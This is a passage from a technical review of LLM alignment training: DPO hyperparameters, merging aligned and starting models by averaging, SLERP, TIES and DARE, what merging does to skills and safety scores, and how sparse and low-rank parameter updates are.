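For full-parameter training, β = 0.1 is a reasonable starting value. Kim and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that smaller ones generally favoured alignment, larger ones generally favoured retention, and 0.1 balanced the two well. The effect of β depends on whether the software sums log-ratios over an answer or averages them per token, so developers should check this before copying a value. Yuan averaged them and used β = 0.5. When both answers are 200 tokens long, that is equivalent to β = 0.0025 with summed log-ratios, which restrains the model far less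 than 0.5 would.

Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, raised gradually over the first tenth of training. Yuan trained LoRA adapters at 0.00005 with no gradual increase, and accuracy on the sorting task fell by 8.6 points in the first 20 updates, perhaps partly for that reason. The tuning study by Mahadik and colleagues showed that good settings may not carry over to another model or dataset, so it is safer to compare a few combinations of learning rate and β.

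One pass over a small, carefully chosen set of preference pairs is a sensible first run. The developer can add data or passes if alignment is still improving and scores on the skill tests are steady. Rafailov and colleagues saw DPO's win rate in conversation peak fairly early and then dip slightly, which they thought might be over-optimisation. Saving checkpoints during training lets the developer return to an earlier version of the model if results get worse.

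The most useful training curves show the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers separately. If the average for the chosen answers falls below zero, displacement has begun. A fall from an earlier peak is a milder warning. *ACPO* (2026) reports a run on a model that handles images and text in which the implicit reward (β times the log-ratio) of the chosen answers rose, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers reached −25. The chosen answers were still likelier than under the reference model, but nearly all of the margin of 27 came from suppressing the rejected ones. Readings are comparable only at the same numerical precision. Yuan's final margin was 7.1 with the compressed 4-bit model used for training and 3.0 with the uncompressed model.

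Training curves can look healthy while a model gets worse at other tasks, as happened in Yuan's run, where the chosen-answer curve stayed flat. The developer should sample answers to the training prompts during the run, to see where any lost probability is going, and run skill tests that include short answers and strict formats. Yuan's model gave invalid labels on 20 per cent of the sorting questions midway through training but only 11 per cent at the end, while valid but wrong labels kept increasing. It also began to write "1" where the extraction test expected "Item 1". Its accuracy on that test was 62 per cent under strict scoring and 99 per cent when equivalent forms were counted as correct.

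## Merging weights: how it is done, and whether it restores skills or only undoes training

If a model loses skills during DPO or RLHF, the developer can average its weights with those of the starting model instead of training again. Averaging moves every parameter part of the way back to its old value, which restores some of the lost skill but also undoes some of the alignment. A merge is therefore justified only if it keeps more skill than a less heavily trained model with the same level of alignment.

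### The formulas

The basic merge applies one formula to every parameter:

merged = (1 − a) × starting + a × aligned

The same formula can be written as

merged = starting + a × change

where the change is the aligned value minus the starting value. Researchers call the full set of changes a task vector. A merge with a = 0.8 keeps 80 per cent of every change, and a value above 1 exaggerates the training. If the alignment step trained LoRA matrices, multiplying their combined output by a gives the same model, so the developer can adjust a without writing a new file.

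Spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line:

merged = [ sin((1 − a)Ω) × starting + sin(aΩ) × aligned ] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of parameters, treated as vectors. Following the arc keeps the merged vector from shrinking. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the midpoint of the straight line between them is 29 per cent shorter than either, while the midpoint of the arc has the full length. If the angle is only 2 degrees, the midpoint of the straight line is just 0.015 per cent shorter, and the two formulas give almost the same model.

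TIES merges several models fine-tuned from the same base model. It keeps only the largest changes in each model. Then, for each parameter, it totals the increases and decreases separately and averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. If fine-tuning changed a parameter by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.03 in three models, a plain average gives +0.01 and TIES gives +0.03.

DARE sets a random share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which leaves the expected change the same. With p = 0.9, it drops nine changes in ten and multiplies the others by 10. DARE-TIES drops changes at random and then applies the TIES rule for choosing directions. That rule has no effect when a developer merges one aligned model with its starting model, because there is only one set of changes.

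The choice of formula made little difference when Hu and colleagues merged the pre-trained and chat versions of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, an equal-parts merge scored 44.1 per cent with SLERP, 44.0 with a plain average and 43.3 with DARE-TIES.

### Why an average can work at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. Averaging can work if the training loss stays low along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. If the loss rises well above its level at both ends, a barrier separates the models, and merges near the middle perform badly.

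Fine-tuning often leaves a model connected to its starting point in this way. Crisostomi shows that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient of the training loss. Halving the task vector is then much like taking a training step half as large. This helps explain why the merged model still works, but also suggests that merging may do little more than undo training.

Even so, undoing part of the training could be worthwhile, because it may reduce the skill loss proportionally more than the alignment gain. For small changes, the alignment gain grows roughly in proportion to a. If the starting model is close to the best it can do on its general skills, a small movement in any direction does almost no harm, and the skill loss grows roughly with a². Suppose the full change brings an alignment gain of 10 points and a skill loss of 4. At a = 0.5, the gain would be 5 points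 and the loss 1. Applying the rest of the change would add 5 points of alignment and remove 3 more points of skill.

This approximation can fail if the change is large, if the starting model was not near its best on a skill, or if a test score does not follow the underlying loss. It also applies to any method that takes a smaller step in the same direction, such as training at a lower learning rate, so an experiment is needed to show whether merging is better than training less.

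### Averaging against other remedies

Lin and colleagues ran the original experiment. To make a starting model, they fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations that users had shared online. They then aligned it with up to ten rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each round used 2,048 prompts, with 32 answers to each. In this run, translation and reading comprehension fell as the reward rose.

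Most of the other remedies were tested by training the starting model again, with the remedy added, on the best answers collected from the whole run. Early stopping used checkpoints from the original run, and the KL penalty was tested separately with PPO.

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a model from earlier in the run | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
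| Weight penalty | Penalises distance from the starting parameters | Five strengths for each of two penalties |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences from the starting model's outputs | Three strengths |
| Replay | Adds pre-training text | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty | Penalises divergence from the starting model's answers | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
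| Averaging | Merges the models before and after alignment | a from 0 to 1 |

All these remedies reduced forgetting but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all of them. Replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. At its highest setting, replay used 1.6 billion tokens of pre-training text, which is about 0.13 per cent of the original data by the paper's token counts, although its main text gives 0.01 per cent. A stronger KL penalty helped, but less than averaging. PPO collapsed at penalties below 0.05, so those settings could not be compared.

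The comparison with early stopping is the best evidence that merging can do more than undo training. The merged models kept more skill at the same reward than checkpoints from earlier in the run, which had only had less training. However, the full comparison used only one small model and measured alignment with a reward model instead of people. Averaging also needs fewer training runs, because researchers can test any number of merges from one run, while each new penalty strength needs its own.

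Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of classification, in which two networks each rely on n useful features and share m of them. If the two tasks are similar, accuracy depends on a quantity that averaging multiplies by √(2n / (n + m)). With ten features each, the factor is 1.41 if the networks share none, 1.15 if they share five and 1 if they share all ten. Averaging helps because it combines different features, which are less likely to fail together. In this model, averaging doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common.

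Alignment and translation are different tasks, but both probably depend on the basic word representations in a network's early layers. Lin and colleagues therefore divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the general skills. Undoing some of the alignment would not explain the higher reward, so this result supports their account.

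They next gave each of the three blocks its own coefficient. To choose the values, they sampled answers from the aligned model, kept about 2,000 with high rewards, and searched for the coefficients that made those answers most likely under the merged model. Three coefficients worked better than one for models aligned by rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Using six or nine blocks also worked better than a single coefficient, but slightly worse than using three, probably because the extra coefficients overfitted the reward.

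A different method, AdaMerging, adjusted all 26 layers using labelled reading questions but did little for common-sense questions. Coefficients tuned on one skill may therefore fail to protect others.

The team also merged Zephyr-7B, which its developers trained with DPO, with the SFT model it came from. Averaging the two again gave a strong trade-off between general skill and helpfulness as judged by another model, and using separate coefficients improved the trade-off further. Lu and colleagues likewise found that averaging SFT and RLHF models reduced the alignment tax but also lowered reward somewhat.

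Lin and colleagues also report that a coefficient of 0.2 reduced the tax without any loss of alignment. Their formula multiplies the aligned model by this coefficient, a, and an appendix describes a scale from the model before RLHF to the model after it. At 0.2, the merge should therefore keep only a fifth of the change, and it would be surprising if this preserved all of the alignment. The claim would be easier to believe if 0.2 were the starting model's share, making a = 0.8, but the paper does not say so. The coefficients for separate blocks are also unclear, because the main text requires them to average a, while a formula in the appendix makes them add up to a. A developer would need to test the value of 0.2 before relying on it.

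### Merges that beat both parents

Hu and colleagues merged pre-trained models with their official chat versions. Unlike Lin and colleagues' SFT model, the pre-trained models had been through no post-training, so each merge partly undid all of the developer's post-training. The table gives results for SLERP at a = 0.5. Each cell lists the pre-trained model, the merge and the chat model, in that order.

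| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 / 44.1 / 39.8 | 0.02 / 0.27 / 0.53 | 19.4 / 47.5 / 77.1 | 16.3 / 43.0 / 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 / 51.9 / 47.8 | 0.04 / 0.22 / 0.48 | 20.3 / 51.9 / 80.6 | 24.9 / 52.6 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 / 45.5 / 43.1 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.45 | 29.4 / 51.4 / 71.4 | 22.6 / 28.7 / 49.0 |
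| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 / 36.5 / 37.7 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.19 | 7.8 / 23.7 / 73.0 | 5.9 / 11.5 / 19.9 |

Three of the four merges scored about 2 points higher on MMLU-Pro than either parent. The test has around 12,000 questions, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's merges only matched the chat model on this test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Llama merge at a = 0.7 scored 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.5 for the pre-trained model and 29.1 for the chat model. This gain is less certain because GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions.

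The small-change argument can account for merges that beat both parents if chat training helps with a test in one way and harms it in another. For Gemma 3 12B, the curve

accuracy = 42.35 + 9.6a − 12.1a²

comes within 0.3 points of all nine SLERP merges on MMLU-Pro, although its two constants come only from the results at a = 0.4 and a = 1. It also works well outside that range. At a = 1.5 it gives 29.5 per cent, which is what Hu and colleagues measured. On this test, the full chat training went well past the best point, which is at about a = 0.4.

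On the instruction-following and mathematics tests, by contrast, no merge beat its chat parent by more than 0.6 points. These tests require the model to write an answer, while the multiple-choice tests in the software Hu and colleagues used usually compare the probabilities of the listed options. That format suits pre-trained models, which may give the right option the highest probability but respond badly when asked to write an answer. The MMLU-Pro gains therefore do not show that a merged model would give better answers in conversation.

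Merging improved results in some other uses. For Gemma 3 12B, merges kept much of the chat model's usefulness and gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of a group's responses, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the chat model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one.

The table compares the percentage of the instruction-following gain that each merge kept with the percentage of the added calibration error that it removed, both calculated from the paper's results.

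| Model | Gain kept, a = 0.5 | Error removed, a = 0.5 | Gain kept, a = 0.9 | Error removed, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 49 | 53 | 98 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 59 | 95 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 | 78 | 65 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | over 100 | 48 | 96 |

If merging only undid training in proportion, the two numbers for each merge would add up to 100. They nearly do for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma at a = 0.5. That model did better at a = 0.9, where merging removed a fifth of the error with almost no loss in instruction following. Llama lost more than half of its instruction-following gain at the same coefficient, though merging almost fully restored its calibration.

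Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default and report that the benefits of merging grow with model size. Their accuracy results for the Gemma models support this, but the Qwen results fit less well. The best Qwen merge beat the chat model by 5.1 points at 3 billion parameters but by only 2.8 at 7 billion, and the best coefficients on MMLU-Pro were 0.9 and 0.7. A default of 0.5 would also be a poor choice for a chat assistant, because it lowered the instruction-following scores of all four models in the table by more than a quarter.

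A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, which is safer than merging. It divides the model's scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes the confidence but not which option comes first. If the developer uses it only to calculate confidence, it can't damage instruction following. Hu and colleagues object that it needs labelled questions for each task and can't improve accuracy.

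### Merges that failed

Harmon and colleagues tested merging on three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and got much worse results. One pair was the pre-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been further pre-trained on a large amount of code. The other two pairs combined Qwen2.5 Instruct with OpenThinker and with OpenThinker3, both made by further training that chat model on worked reasoning. The paper's coefficient is the starting model's share, so its 0.2 corresponds to a = 0.8.

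The table shows corrected forgetting for the Coder merges, as a percentage of questions. The paper labels the baseline as the pre-trained model, but it was probably Coder, because the accuracy figures beside the results match Coder's.

| Formula | a = 0.8 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| SLERP | 12.3 | 13.9 |

Going all the way back from Coder to the pre-trained model would lose about 6.2 per cent by the same measure. The merges at a = 0.2 were most of the way back but had lost considerably more, which suggests a barrier between the two models. The conclusion is the same if the paper's label is right, because the full move from the pre-trained model to Coder lost 7.6 per cent, which is also less than the merges lost.

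The OpenThinker3 merges broke down more obviously. Even a small share of the chat model made the output degenerate, often repeating words or phrases without reaching an answer. The OpenThinker merges, by contrast, scored slightly higher overall than OpenThinker itself on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, though they got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly. Only one of them, a plain average with a = 0.2, also scored slightly higher than the chat model.

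### Why the results differ

Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models had moved further apart than those in most merging studies. They did not test this, but some of the evidence is consistent with it. Qwen2.5-Coder had gone through far more additional training than an alignment step normally involves. OpenThinker, which merged successfully, had trained on about 114,000 examples, while OpenThinker3, which did not, had trained on about 1.2 million. The two formulas should also give similar results when models are close together, as they did for Gemma, but for the Coder merges the results differed by 4.6 to 6.2 points.

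The type of training may contribute, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 both learned from worked reasoning. A chat model is trained to answer fairly quickly and a reasoning model to work at length, so merging the two might produce a model that starts a long solution but cannot finish it. None of these studies tested the effect of training type by varying it while holding the distance between the models constant.

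Harmon and colleagues also note that other researchers often merge eight or more models. The number of models probably isn't decisive here, since Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues got good results by merging two.

The teams disagree partly because they judged success differently. Hu and colleagues looked for higher average accuracy, while Harmon and colleagues counted each answer lost, so a merge could raise the average and still show moderate forgetting by Harmon's count. Lin and colleagues accepted a merge that scored below the starting model on general skills, as long as it kept more skill than the other remedies at the same reward.

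The test format probably matters too. Harmon and colleagues required written reasoning, so a model that began repeating itself failed. A test that only compares the probabilities of listed options would miss this fault. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging for alignment could cause degenerate text even when overall performance seemed to improve. Developers should therefore read long answers from a merged model before trusting its test scores.

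The successful merges mostly involved models that were still well connected, and the clearest gains were in calibration and multiple-choice accuracy. Lin and colleagues' results are the closest guide for a model aligned by a fairly short DPO or RLHF run, but the developer still needs to check that the merged model can write properly.

### What happens to safety training

Merging with a starting model that has had little safety training brings back some of that model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested this with ToxiGen, where a higher score means less toxicity, and WMDP, where a higher score means more knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm.

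| a | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

Most of the ToxiGen loss came between a = 1 and a = 0.9, where Gemma's score fell by 28 points although its instruction-following score fell by only 1. Hu and colleagues do not explain the drop. The standard version of ToxiGen in their testing software asks whether a statement is hateful, and a model that gave nearly every statement the same answer would get a score like Gemma's, which is almost constant up to a = 0.5. If they used that version, the merges may have become worse at recognising hateful text without writing more of it.

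Hu and colleagues' figures do not quite support their claim that no merge is less safe than the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. Every Qwen merge scored slightly below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and most merges scored slightly above both parents on WMDP. The claim is also little help to a company whose customers currently use the chat model, because the merge would replace a safer model.

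Neither test measures refusals. A merged model might have no more knowledge of weapons than its parents and still be much more likely to answer questions about them. The risk depends on which parent had the safety training. If alignment trained the model to refuse, merging it with the starting model may weaken its refusals. Fine-tuning a safe chat model on a narrow task can damage its safety training even if the data are harmless, and merging the result with the original chat model may then restore some refusals.

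The developer should test refusals on the merged model, because a sudden change like the one on ToxiGen would make an estimate based on the two parent models unreliable. A small test can miss rare failures. A model that refuses all 300 unsafe requests in a test could still fail on as many as 1 per cent of such requests. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a merge can correct a model that refuses too much.

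### Choosing the coefficient

The aligned model should normally be merged with the model from just before the alignment step. For DPO, this is usually the SFT model, which can already hold a conversation. Merging with the pre-trained model would undo some of the SFT as well. Both models must have the same architecture and vocabulary, and every merged model should be tested with the same chat format as the aligned model.

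Before looking at results, the developer should set minimum levels for alignment, refusals and any skill the product needs. A first sweep might test a = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 along with both parents, and it should include long written answers. If the merge at 0.5 is worse than both parents at predicting ordinary text, or often repeats itself, there may be a barrier between the models, and only values close to 1 are worth pursuing.

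Results at neighbouring coefficients should also be similar. When Hu and colleagues merged Qwen2.5 7B by plain averaging, its instruction-following score was 50.1 per cent at a = 0.5, 32.7 at 0.6 and 56.9 at 0.9. With SLERP, the scores at the same coefficients were 51.4, 53.4 and 56.8, while MMLU-Pro accuracy was almost identical under the two formulas. Jumps like those under plain averaging could come from unstable output or a fault in the testing, and the developer should find out which before choosing a value.

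The table gives an invented example of the small-change argument for alignment and general skill, in which the total skill loss is 8 per cent.

| a | Preferred to the starting model (%) | General skill kept (%) | Unsafe requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 62 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 99.5 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 98 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 65 | 95.5 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 93.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 70 | 92 | 97 |

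If the developer requires only a preference rate of 65 per cent, a = 0.75 is enough and recovers 3.5 of the 8 points of lost skill. If the model must also refuse at least 94 per cent of unsafe requests, the best of the tested values is 0.9, which recovers only 1.5 points. The developer could then try 0.85 and 0.95 to see whether a finer choice makes a difference.

The developer should run the same tests on an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. If a checkpoint with a preference rate of 68 per cent keeps 93.5 per cent of the general skill, the merge at a = 0.9 has done no better than stopping early. If a checkpoint with that preference rate keeps only 91 per cent, that would be a good reason to prefer the merge. Separate coefficients for blocks of layers are worth trying only if a single coefficient already helps, and the developer should test them on skills that were not used to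 choose them.

The chosen merge then needs a final test on new questions, because the best score in a sweep is partly luck. If nine merges were equally good and their scores had independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. Merges tested on the same questions share some of their error, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as the improvement the developer is looking for. If the merge no longer beats the aligned model on the new questions, or fails the full safety tests, the developer should keep the aligned model.

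## What each method changes inside the model

A merge shrinks, drops or combines the changes that training made to a model's parameters, so its effect depends partly on what those changes look like. Researchers have measured how many parameters change during training and where in the model they are. Some have also checked whether the groups of components that carry out a task survive.

### How many parameters change

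*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares released models with their starting models. It counts a parameter as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 0.00001 between the two, and repeats the count with stricter limits. The table shows the percentage of unchanged parameters.

| Model | Training | Limit of 0.00001 | Limit of 0.00000001 |
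|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |

SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent of parameters unchanged. The PPO and GRPO models in the table were trained on mathematics, so their figures are indirect evidence about RLHF for conversation.

The changes reached nearly every layer and matrix in similar proportions. The main exception was the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale signals inside the network and hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning rarely changed the parameters that turn words into vectors or vectors back into words. SFT changed the vector-to-word parameters considerably.

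Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged parameters mattered. They trained a model normally, noted which parameters had changed, and repeated the run with all the others frozen. With DPO, the second model averaged 41.9 per cent on five tests of reasoning, science and mathematics, compared with 40.3 for the first. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the second model scored 72.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 for the first. Training only the changed parameters was enough to reproduce the gains. This approach doesn't save computing, because the developer has to finish the first run to learn which parameters to train.

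The researchers also describe the two models as nearly identical, but the evidence is weaker. In the DPO experiment, 94 per cent of the parameters matched, most of them because neither run had changed them. If training left 81 per cent unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, only about two thirds of the rest matched. All the parameters matched under a looser limit of 0.0001. However, at the learning rate of 0.0000005, a parameter would need about 200 full-sized updates in the same direction to move that far, so the limit may have been too loose to tell the models apart.

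Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose which parameters to train before training began. They ranked them by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter alters the probabilities of the model's own answers. When they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, training only the top 0.1 per cent of parameters produced 85 per cent of the mathematical improvement from full training, and training the top 5 per cent produced 99 per cent. Random selections of the same size did much worse. These results don't measure how much of the model's other skill survived.

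### Rounding and the learning rate

Many of the parameters that look unchanged did receive updates, but rounding hid them. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the smallest visible change at roughly 1/256 of a parameter's size, or 0.00008 here. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, a parameter of 0.02 would need about 26 updates in the same direction before its stored value changed. In the paper's GRPO runs, about 99 per cent of parameters had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same.

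Training software often keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the parameters, where small updates add up until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 values. Software that keeps only the bfloat16 values loses those updates. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, first trained models with only bfloat16 values and found that 77 to 98 per cent of parameters never changed. With 32-bit parameters, more than 99.99 per cent changed, under DPO as well as SFT. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise found that reinforcement learning in 32-bit precision gave identical performance without any sparsity in the updates.

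Counting how many parameters changed can show a developer whether rounding discarded most of a run's updates. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training that updates bfloat16 values directly needs a higher learning rate to compensate for this rounding, so a rate copied from a 32-bit DPO run may barely change the model.

The share of parameters counted as unchanged also depends on the counting method. Wu and colleagues used the 0.00001 limit and found 77 per cent of parameters unchanged in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with GRPO. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted every change that bfloat16 can represent and found 54 per cent unchanged in the same model. A fixed limit misses changes to very small parameters, such as a doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002. Even with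 the more careful count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of parameters unchanged, while SFT left at most 19 per cent.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the training answers, because a model should need less adjustment to learn from answers it would probably have written itself. They found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91 per cent of parameters unchanged, compared with only 7 or 8 per cent for DPO on unfamiliar answers. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference. But some of these comparisons rely on released models, whose learning rates and other settings may also have differed.

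Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) controlled those settings in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities, and varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers. At a learning rate of 0.00001, between 85.3 and 89.6 per cent of parameters moved by less than 0.000001. At 0.00005, the share fell to between 51.9 and 60.0 per cent. Training on the student's answers never produced a sparser update than training on the teacher's.

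Sparsity may therefore depend on the training settings as much as on the method. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparent sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared at a higher learning rate. In practice, developers can't raise the rate very far. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005, and reinforcement learning generally uses lower rates than SFT. The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, also affects sparsity. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain gradient descent changed far fewer parameters than AdamW, a version of the usual Adam algorithm.

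### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

A sparse update changes few parameters. A low-rank update may change all of them, but only in a few independent patterns. The table shows an example of each for a 3×3 matrix.

| Row | Sparse update | Low-rank update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03, 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 |
| 2 | 0, 0.02, 0 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 |
| 3 | 0, 0, −0.01 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 |

The sparse update changes three of the nine entries, but no row is a combination of the others, so it has full rank, which is 3. The low-rank update changes all nine entries, but its second and third rows are multiples of the first, so its rank is 1.

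LoRA limits the rank of an update before training starts. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. These numbers form two smaller matrices, whose product can still change every entry in the full matrix.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates from DPO and reinforcement learning had at least 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank. This figure is not very informative, because rank is the number of independent patterns in an update, and barely detectable patterns count as much as strong ones. Altaf counted only patterns at least 1 per cent as strong as the strongest, and found that random noise had 99.6 per cent of full rank and an SFT update had 97.3 per cent.

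Stable rank gives more weight to strong patterns. It is the total squared strength of all the patterns divided by the squared strength of the strongest. In the sparse example, the strengths are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so the stable rank is 0.0014/0.0009, or about 1.6, although the ordinary rank is 3. In Altaf's tests on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, the stable rank was 43.6 per cent of the maximum for noise, 9.7 per cent for SFT and 5.3 per cent for DPO, so the SFT and DPO updates had a few strong patterns and many weak ones. But stable rank does not show whether alignment worked. When Altaf swapped half of the preference labels at random, so that DPO had nothing useful to learn, the stable rank was still 5.5 per cent of the maximum.

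Zhu and colleagues studied which entries of a model's weight matrices change during training. They rebuilt each matrix using only its strongest patterns and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and it preserved the strongest patterns much better than SFT did. Models trained with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, resembled the reinforcement learning models in both respects.

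Rounding could explain part of this result, since principal weights tend to be large and large numbers need bigger changes to register. The training experiments are better evidence. Reinforcement learning made the least progress when only the principal half of the parameters was trained. Freezing the weights that were both principal and large, which left about 70 per cent to train, gave results close to those of normal training. PiSSA, a LoRA adapter that starts from a matrix's strongest patterns, also brought no clear gain and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

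### What a merge does to the update

A plain average of an aligned model and its starting model shrinks every change by the same factor, so the rank and location of the update stay the same. TIES and DARE remove some changes completely. The table shows each method applied to changes in four parameters.

| Method | Changes that remain |
|---|---|
| Aligned model, no merge | +0.040, −0.020, +0.010, +0.002 |
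| Plain average, a = 0.5 | +0.020, −0.010, +0.005, +0.001 |
| TIES, keeping the larger half | +0.040, −0.020, 0, 0 |
| DARE, dropping half (one random draw) | 0, −0.040, +0.020, 0 |

TIES may do nothing to an update that is already sparse. If training changed only 15 per cent of the parameters and TIES keeps the update for the 20 per cent that changed most, it removes nothing.

Rounding can also distort a plain average. Suppose training moved a parameter by one bfloat16 step. With a = 0.25, the merged value lies a quarter of the way along that step, and saving it in bfloat16 rounds it back to the starting value. With a = 0.75, it rounds to the full change. Small changes may therefore disappear or remain at full size instead of shrinking, so the developer should test a merge in the number format it will run in.

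Averaging several aligned models weakens any change found in only one of them. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that reinforcement learning had specialised for coding, using tools and remembering long texts. Training had changed 3.2, 46.2 and 54.3 per cent of their parameters respectively. In an even average of the three, a change found in only one model shrinks to a third of its size. When the researchers shrank a model's unshared changes by that amount, its performance on its own task fell sharply. Their remedy averages the shared changes and keeps the unshared ones at full size or larger.

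Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter reinforcement learning models and found that every standard method scored below the parents' average on school mathematics. The same methods beat the parents' average when merging two SFT models, though these had started from lower scores. The two reinforcement learning updates were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost no direction in common. Such updates can still change the same parameters, as do changes of (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), which are at right angles. This problem arises when merging separately trained models, but not when merging an aligned model with its own starting point.

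LoRA can make the sparsity of parameter updates irrelevant to a merge. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained with LoRA had dense updates in the same places regardless of what they had learned, because of how LoRA works. Merging methods that treat each parameter separately then gave nearly the same result as plain averaging.

### Which circuits survive

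In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and examined its 576 attention heads, which move information between parts of a text. To find a circuit, they replaced some heads' outputs with their outputs on an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped. They then searched for a small set of heads for which this replacement was enough to change the model's answer.

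The original model's circuit had 297 heads. After reinforcement learning, the circuit had about 296 heads and included 68 per cent of the original ones. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it had about 265 heads and included 52 per cent of the original ones. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's earlier skills than SFT did, but it learned the new task more slowly.

The SFT figure is close to chance, because 265 heads picked at random would include 46 per cent of the original circuit on average. The chance figure for reinforcement learning is 51 per cent. SFT may have reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the search may pick somewhat different heads each time. Repeating the search on the unaltered model would show how much of the difference is noise.

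It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning preserved the original heads or restored them. The paper describes applying it to the SFT model, but the training curves show both methods starting with the original circuit intact. The paper also identifies the circuits using questions about chemistry, the subject the model was learning, so the overlap does not directly measure the circuits behind its other skills.

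### Which measures predict lost skill

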